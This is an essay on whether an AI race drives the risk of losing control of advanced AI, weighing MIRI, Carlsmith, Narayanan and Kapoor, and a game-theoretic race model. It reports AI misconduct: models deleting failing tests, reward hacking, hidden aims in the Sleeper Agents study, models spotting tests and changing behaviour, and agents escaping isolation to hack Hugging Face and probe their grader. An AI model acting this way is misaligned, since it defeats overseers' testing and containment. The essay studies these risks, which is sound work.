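MIRI expects loss of control whether a private company, a military, a democracy or a dictatorship builds advanced AI, so it sees no point in hoping that the right people build it first. But a race greatly affects whether anyone builds it at all. A cautious project that discovers it is building something dangerous can stop, but others may carry on.

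On this view, the two kinds of attributable fraction from the first section differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe 95% of the time if somebody built it during a race and 90% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the race raises the chance that somebody builds it from 45% to 90%.

| | Race | No race | Share due to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
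| Chance of catastrophe if built | 95% | 90% | About 5% |
| Chance that somebody builds it | 90% | 45% | |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 85.5% | 40.5% | About 53% |

Someone who accepts these numbers would expect safety to improve little if developers were less hurried, but would still strongly want to end the race. MIRI's proposals fit this view. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it, backed by tracking chips and restricting advanced AI work to monitored sites. It also says that countries must stop treating AI as an international rivalry.

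How much a race changes the risk from superintelligence, once somebody builds it, depends on what would happen without one. MIRI thinks that safe superintelligence is possible in principle but might take several generations of researchers. If the race ended and a single company took two extra years, the 90% in the table might be about right. The figure could be far lower after a fifty-year ban, because people might have learned how to align AI in the meantime. So even on MIRI's view, the race may account for a large share of the risk when the alternative is a very long delay.

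MIRI doubts that even a well-funded and well-intentioned crash programme would find a solution, because so few people could tell a working solution from a fatal one. A single world laboratory would have the same shortage of expertise, at least at first.

### Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over

The most disputed part of MIRI's argument is its claim that developers will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it, and many of the problems might not appear in weaker systems.

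In the comments on *The Problem* at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, critics and defenders of the essay disagreed partly about how quickly AI would surpass people. The essay claims that very soon after AI can do a task at all, it vastly outperforms people at that task. One critic objected that this had not been true of chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming, and a defender conceded that the passage exaggerated. The speed matters because several years of AI at roughly the human level would give researchers time to study its failures and to use it for safety research. One critic estimated that three years at that level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

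A defender replied that slow progress does not remove the problem, because people must still be right the first time about how an AI will behave once it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They can learn a good deal while it is weak, but they face the same problem whether it takes a day or ten years to become that powerful.

The critic accepted that the two situations differ but asked whether the differences mattered, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The defender asked the critic to suppose that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. If early signs reveal half of them and researchers foresee half of the rest, nobody has prepared for the remaining six. The critic answered that safety techniques that had worked through many generations of AI would probably work for one more. The defender replied that today's techniques are already failing,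 and pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes deleted tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument on one point. Superintelligence would operate under new conditions, which shows that precautions might fail. To show that they probably would, MIRI needs to say which new conditions would defeat which precautions. Deception is a plausible candidate, since a system that hid its goals would behave well in every test until it was strong enough to stop hiding them. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is weaker support for a probability above 90%, which requires nearly every approach to fail.

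How much a race matters also depends on whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI. If they do, a race does great harm by using up valuable time. If they don't, a patient developer may be almost as likely to fail as a hurried one. Other critics, covered in a later section, doubt earlier steps in MIRI's argument, including the claim that superintelligence is close.

### Carlsmith's six premises

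Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for research on AI risk. He considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The table calls them "powerful planning systems". He does not assume superintelligence or a sudden leap in ability. He uses "power-seeking" to mean efforts to gain or keep power that the designers did not intend and that result from flaws in the system's objectives.

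His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful planning systems | 65% | None in his reasoning, though a race could bring the date forward |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Small; the main incentive is that they are useful |
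| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Some; rivalry makes risky systems more tempting |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Considerable; cautious developers feel pressure to follow reckless ones |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Some; rivalry makes it costly to correct mistakes |
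| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some of the original numbers also look dated. In 2021 Carlsmith could reasonably doubt whether planning would be useful enough for companies to build it into their systems, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of about 9.9%.

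### Where competition enters the calculation

A monopolist would still have most of the incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith expects planning systems mainly because people want AI to do things that require planning, such as running experiments or managing a business. He also counts cases in which planning is only the cheapest way to get some other ability. Similarly, if people want tables and the only affordable ones are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to be flammable.

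For the third premise, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and military strategies in return for food, but they would take power if they saw a chance. During a pandemic, somebody would surely use them, even without a rival. They could also help win elections and wars, where anyone who refused their help would lose to someone who accepted it. The third premise covers the temptation to use them both with and without a rival, and Carlsmith does not say how much of the 40% belongs to each.

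Competition has its clearest role in the fourth premise. Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to use dangerous systems first and the others to feel that they must follow or be left behind. But part of the risk comes from the number of developers. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if none of them is in a hurry. Ending the race without reducing the number of developers would not remove that part of the risk.

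The fifth premise is about whether people recover from the first disasters. Carlsmith thinks they often would, through recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, and he points out that countries have held back from human cloning. Competition could make recovery harder, because if safe methods make AI slower or less capable, developers who adopt them fall behind those who do not. People in the field call this loss of speed or capability the "alignment tax".

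Carlsmith did not estimate the risk without a race. The next table shows what his method would give under two invented assumptions about how far the probabilities of his premises would fall. Both assumptions keep the first premise at 65% and the sixth at 95%.

| | Carlsmith's figures | Ending the race helps a little | Ending the race helps a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 2 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
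| Premise 3 | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 55% | 30% |
| Premise 5 | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Share due to the race | | 35% | 90% |

No premise in the middle column falls by more than ten percentage points, but the total falls by about a third because the reductions multiply. In the same proportions, a starting risk of 10% would fall to about 6.5% with the middle column's reductions and 1% with the other column's. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's whole argument could therefore see the race as a secondary cause or as nearly the entire problem. His premises explain how people could lose control without a race, but not how likely that is.

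A reviewer objected in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying six probabilities may push estimates down, because the method asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The list of what must go right for the world to become safe might be long too. Soares raised a similar concern. Carlsmith replied in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. His report includes a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match is only mildly reassuring, since he chose the second set of numbers after working with the first. He also accepts that catastrophes could happen in ways his premises do not cover, which would make his total too low.

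### Whether developers' choices decide the risk

Carlsmith finds the third premise hard to judge, and his argument is most open to attack there. Developers decide a great deal about the AI they build. They choose how to train it and what to reward, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and keep it away from situations in which it might cause harm. This makes humanity's position different from that of chimpanzees, to which it is sometimes compared. Chimpanzees' fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species, but as Carlsmith points out, they did nothing to steer human evolution.

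On this view, people lose control of highly capable AI because developers choose badly, not because of anything about the AI itself, and a careful developer could make the risk small. Carlsmith himself thinks that training systems strongly against any visible power-seeking might reduce the risk a lot. He also mentions the drug industry, where companies compete fiercely to be first to market, but regulation, lawsuits and market pressure have apparently prevented a race to the bottom on safety.

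Nobody yet knows which choices would be enough to keep advanced AI under control. A drug company can test a medicine on people much like its future patients, but an AI developer cannot safely put a system in a position to take over and see whether it does. A system that behaves well in a test might have the intended goals, or it might have recognised that good behaviour is the way to get released. MIRI warns that penalising dangerous-looking reasoning in training can teach a system to conceal that reasoning.

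OpenAI admitted this gap in July 2023, when it said that its current techniques would not work on superintelligence and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a series of resignations. Jan Leike, the team's former leader, accused the company of neglecting safety work and leaving the team badly short of resources. Any laboratory would have lacked the techniques, even without a race. But how much to give the team was the company's decision, and competition may have influenced it.

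Residual risk is the chance of losing control that remains after a developer has taken every available precaution. It can be substantial even if developers' choices matter a great deal. Suppose that careless developers would lose control of superintelligence 30% of the time and the most careful ones 8% of the time. Care then lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but no available precaution removes the other 8. Even if the race were the only reason for carelessness, ending it could remove at most 22/30 of the risk, or about 73%. To reduce the remainder, researchers would have to invent new precautions, or everyone would have to refrain from building the system.

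### What the evidence showed in 2023 and what has changed

In October 2023 Hadshar, of the research organisation AI Impacts, reviewed the evidence for this reasoning. The review drew on published work, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI. Hadshar acknowledges that no sceptics were interviewed. Hadshar concluded that the evidence for misaligned power-seeking was "concerning but inconclusive".

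The best-supported claim was that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, as in reward hacking. An existing collection held more than 70 examples, mostly from games and simulations, but a few systems had done real harm. One healthcare system learned to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. In another study, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes suddenly.

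There was weaker evidence that systems learn a wrong goal that happens to match the right one during training. Researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found examples like this only in demonstrations, and nobody could look inside the agent to check whether it had a goal or just a habit.

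For power-seeking itself, the theory was much more developed than the evidence. Larger language models were more likely to express a wish to gain power or avoid shutdown, but they may have been imitating text written by people. Hadshar found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. The systems of 2023 may not yet have been capable or goal-directed enough to do so. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the absence of power-seeking in weak systems would not be evidence for or against it.

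In January 2024, Anthropic researchers published "Sleeper Agents", a study in which they gave a model secret instructions during training. According to MIRI, the model kept the instructions secret when they evaluated it and reasoned, rather badly, about when to lie so that it would be released. Apollo Research reported similar findings later that year about OpenAI's o1-preview model. The Anthropic study shows that a model can hide an aim from its testers, but because the researchers had supplied the aim, it does not show that models acquire such aims by themselves.

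By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues could cite systems that had knowingly broken rules to earn a reward, even though the rules were meant to constrain them. OpenAI's agents did this when they hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Carlsmith lists hacking as one form that power-seeking might take, so it is now harder to claim that power-seeking has no real-world examples. Still, breaking into a system to earn a reward falls far short of trying to gain lasting power over people.

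Rendall and colleagues also report that the most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. This bears on Carlsmith's third premise because developers rely on tests to find dangerous systems before releasing them. If systems behave differently during tests, careful testing may reduce the risk less than some people expect.

Opinion remains divided on whether misaligned power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk. Rendall and colleagues still quote Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify great confidence either that it does or that it doesn't. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. Such surveys record what researchers expect, and many of those researchers may be relying on the same theoretical arguments.

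The failures seen so far give some reason to expect trouble even without a race, because a lone developer would have to rely on the same imperfect rewards and limited evidence about a system's goals. But the advanced systems that showed these failures were built by competing companies, so nobody yet knows how many of the failures a developer with no rivals and plenty of time would have fixed.

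## The view that both dangers are overstated

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think AI belongs with electricity and the internet, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat advanced AI as unlike any earlier invention. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's influential 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, plays down both loss of control and the race. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

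### Why AI might change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three parts of AI progress that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product, and it spreads only as fast as people change their habits, workplaces and laws. A new model might take months to build, but a hospital that wants to use it still needs a product, evidence that the product works, and staff who know when to distrust it.

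Safety requirements slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. The game-playing program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

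Adoption can be slow even without safety concerns. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its harm once people use it, rather than while developers are building it, so how fast its use spreads matters for both dangers. If use spreads slowly, operators and regulators have time to notice and correct failures.

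Critics make two objections to this reasoning. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, rejects the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI similar to earlier technologies. The second objection seems logically right. A slow start gives people more time, but how useful that time is depends on what comes afterward.

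### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They doubt that anyone can rank species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence. They think the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. In their view, AI is one more such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

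They argue that loss of control requires two steps. AI first becomes more capable, and its capability then gives it power over people. They accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the second step by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do. MIRI, in contrast, expects a sufficiently capable system to get around any such limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI easily beats people at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more for control, because a system that could talk its guards into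 anything could persuade them to release it.

This part of the argument has a gap. People using AI are more capable than the AI alone only while it is helping them. If a system works against its users, they have to do without its help or rely on another system that might have the same fault.

### Why regulation might restrain a race

*AI as Normal Technology* defines an arms race as competitors deploying ever more powerful AI without enough oversight, so that reckless developers drive out careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once neglected safety to compete, because other people bore the cost of accidents and customers could not tell safe products from dangerous ones. Inspections, liability and labelling ended these races by making the companies bear that cost.

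Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that this can work for AI is self-driving cars. They describe Waymo, which became the leader, as cautious. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence to operate and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. These companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. It is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than to blame a car for a crash. They therefore want separate rules for each sector, and early efforts to collect evidence in new sectors.

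They see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that lets companies use unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. They concede that a government locked in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win, but saw no sign of this in 2025.

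This argument depends on accidents staying local. If a misaligned system could do damage worldwide, much of the harm from a reckless country's AI would fall on others, as it did with the steamboat companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that there is no authority above states to stop such a race, and that opponents of AI regulation already warn of losing ground to competitors. Optimism about races between countries therefore depends partly on optimism about misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, and they do not address the preventive wars and automated weapons discussed in the first section.

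### Why familiar engineering might contain misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system that took orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones, because companies give machines more responsibility only as the machines prove reliable. In their example, an owner tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot runs red lights or steals the paper clips, the owner will switch it off and send it back.

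For the failures that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods that engineers already use. A system should have access only to what its task requires ("least privilege"). Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, monitors alert people to unusual behaviour, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Defending power grids and computer networks against criminals also protects them against misaligned AI. The two do not want people to approve every action, because the reviewers would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less safe competitor, so even their account of control has to allow for competition.

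A deceptive system could pass the shop test by behaving well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. The AI Futures Project rejects the claim that control is enough without alignment. The dispute depends on whether detection will improve faster than concealment. The last section's finding that models can often recognise tests counts against relying on good behaviour in small tasks.

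*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war within ten years is different, because no measurement today could reveal what leaders will decide.

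The AI Futures Project reads the comparison as a reason to give the risk low priority, but it is a stronger argument for more research. Astronomers could expect better measurements years before 2032, whereas the decisive evidence about AI might come only once a system had enough power to stop pretending to be safe.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggested that readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model was disappointing may not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute it, because the thesis is mainly about how quickly society absorbs what AI can do.

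Advances in AI models have nevertheless put some of the essay's details out of date. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said that AI's abilities in software engineering and in AI research itself were advancing very rapidly. He and Kapoor had argued in the original essay that their thesis would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. Narayanan now said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a break with the past occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement, though he said no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a real concession, because people worried about superintelligence expect recursive self-improvement.

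The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Isolation is a familiar safety engineering method, and here it failed. The attack also came from models that the company was still testing, the main one for internal use only, which counts against the view that harm comes mostly from use. However, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the episode fell far short of a catastrophe. It is evidence that engineers applied the familiar methods badly, but it does not show whether those methods would have been enough if applied well.

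In their September response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take the attack and several similar events seriously and call them loss-of-control incidents. They write that the AI safety community largely saw a crisis of alignment, and present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

In November they joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation, STABL, to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and call for resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks and recover, to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan still hold their main conclusion, but they now list the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which would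 overturn it, among the things that need better evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two specific predictions, about persuasion and forecasting, are harder to score. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, to support the idea that a superintelligence could talk people out of switching it off. A general advantage in persuasion makes the first prediction look weaker but does not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not excel at getting people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, they admitted that they did not know how much allowance to make for well-known human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated confidence, so an AI system could beat skilled forecasters without clearly refuting the prediction. Their most important prediction is that adoption will take decades, and a year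 and a half is too short to test it.

### Whether AI research would speed itself up

Narayanan's concession depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that this is a striking claim that needs strong evidence and does not have it. One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

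Another reason is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes ten months, including one month for a physical experiment that can't be sped up. Even an infinitely fast AI researcher could make the project only ten times faster. Physical limits on chips and energy would also eventually slow growth.

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously reply that AI would increase the supply of researchers as well as ideas. Rendall and colleagues describe several loops that could reinforce one another. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, help manufacture more of them, and copy itself. They still list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest opposing work.

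The two sides disagree about whether AI would add researchers faster than ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling also requires 50% more work than the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or 9 months, and the third takes less than 7. Progress accelerates until it reaches some physical limit, and however many doublings occur before then, they take less than four years in total. If every doubling instead requires 150% more work, the second takes 15 months, the third takes almost 19, and progress slows down. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, and the history of human research does not settle which case applies to AI.

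Even if Thorstad is right, losing control of advanced AI remains possible, since Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. But slower progress would give developers more time to learn from weaker systems, and a small lead would be less likely to grow into a decisive advantage. That would weaken the incentive to race and make the race less dangerous.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

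In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. In their view, people have that drive because they descend from social animals whose rank affected their survival. AI has no such ancestry, and its designers choose its goals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year with an example of instrumental convergence, discussed in the previous section. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would still have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off before it finished. The example doesn't dispute LeCun's point about evolution, but it makes that point much less reassuring.

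LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of its objectives or have no way to add new ones. The dispute is then about whether designers can reliably give a system the objectives they choose, which is the part of alignment that MIRI considers unsolved. The attack on Hugging Face modestly supports Russell, because Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents broke in to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

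A state could also deliberately supply the ambition that an AI lacks. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests, and think the most powerful systems are likely to come from states seeking more influence. An AI with no desire to dominate could still be very good at helping its owner dominate.

### Threats beyond conception

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. The phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is only a placeholder for a definition. Fearon compares the resulting debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go.

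In Fearon's example, someone suggests that AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system. The country could respond by disconnecting the system from outside networks. The person then suggests that AI could brainwash the people who run it. Fearon admits to having no answer to that, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. If AI is assumed to be capable of anything, no defence works, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build such AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

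Fearon focuses on what superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, or know which way a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of disagreements. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to cancel out nuclear deterrence. If one side built a near-perfect missile shield, for instance, the other could smuggle small nuclear devices across the border. If deterrence survived, being first would matter much less, and neither a frantic arms race nor a preventive attack would be worth the risk.

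Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This reply answers anyone who dismisses superintelligence because it is vague. It is a weaker answer to Fearon's practical complaint that nobody can plan for a threat with no limits, and Fearon does try to set some limits.

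The reply may also rebut a claim Fearon does not make. Of five security problems that other analysts associate with AGI, Fearon thinks two, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. Fearon claims no considered view on a third, AI systems that threaten security through their own agency. Fearon is therefore sceptical of decisive advantage, and so of the case for racing, but not of loss of control. Fearon worries more that AGI will help terrorists and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and spread distrust.

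### Two dangers without extreme priority

Critics who think both dangers are overstated can still treat them as separate. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses arms races and misalignment separately, and proposes regulation by sector for the first and layers of technical defence for the second. Its authors can agree that either could happen without the other and still think that neither should dominate policy. They would also reject any attempt to calculate the race's share of the risk, because they think there are no similar past events or precise models on which to base estimates of AI risk. In their view, the fractions in earlier sections would be calculated from guesses.

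Rendall and colleagues answer that the possible harm is so great that ignoring the warnings would be foolish even if they are probably unfounded. That is persuasive if precautions do little harm themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else with weaker defences. Making AI widely available would spread power and strengthen those defences, but might release a dangerous system. They therefore favour measures that help in either case, such as monitoring how people use AI, reporting failures and protecting democratic institutions.

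Narayanan and Kapoor would expect accidents and some misalignment to remain if the race ended, at a level that engineers could manage. If AI could be reliably controlled, they would expect competition in civilian AI to be much less dangerous, because they define an arms race by its lack of oversight and control. But people would still use controllable AI to put others out of work, monitor them and entrench their own power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms deserve far more attention.

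## A mathematical model of an AI race

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations about AI risk because the inputs are guesses. A mathematical model of a race has the same weakness, but its builders have to write down their assumptions, so readers can check which ones produce the conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents an early, often cited model of how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

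### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which everyone expects to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

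For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2. It would lose to a less skilled team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3. The chance of disaster would then be 80% instead of 50%.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. A company can have enmity without hatred if it expects to lose its business to the winner.

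The teams in this model care about safety because they would lose everything in a disaster. They cut precautions only when a better chance of winning outweighs the added danger. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and both teams have enmity e = 0.8, so each values the other's success at 0.2. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can win by setting its safety just below 0.8. The next table shows what the follower gains by doing this instead of letting the leader win.

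| Leader's safety | Safety at which the follower can just win | Value to the follower of winning | Value to the follower of letting the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |

In the first two rows, the follower prefers to win, so the leader must cut its precautions to stay ahead. At a safety level of 0.25, the follower no longer gains by undercutting the leader. The leader wins, and its AI causes a disaster 75% of the time.

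The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − D, which is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower undercuts the leader if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore

s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

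This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the case where capabilities are public. Either increasing the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could choose total safety. Two evenly matched teams (D = 0) would take no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

This result complicates the idea that a leading country or company should hurry to extend its lead. In the model, a lead is useful because the leader can use it to take precautions. But the formula assumes the leader already has its lead and knows exactly how large it is, and the model leaves out any risks the leader took to get ahead.

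### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They consider three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. With e = 0.8, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

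| | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 37.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 63% | 80% | 12% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 59% | 79% | 24% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in all three situations when μ is 1. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is very high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Apart from such cases, Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

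Ignorance is safest in every column. The paper's abstract says more broadly that danger increases the more teams know about one another, but this does not hold in the middle column or the one before it. When μ is 1, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge. The paper reports that this can happen when enmity is below its maximum and skill matters little.

Newer models support the finding about the number of competitors more clearly than the finding about information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and the chance of "doom" rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's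 public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

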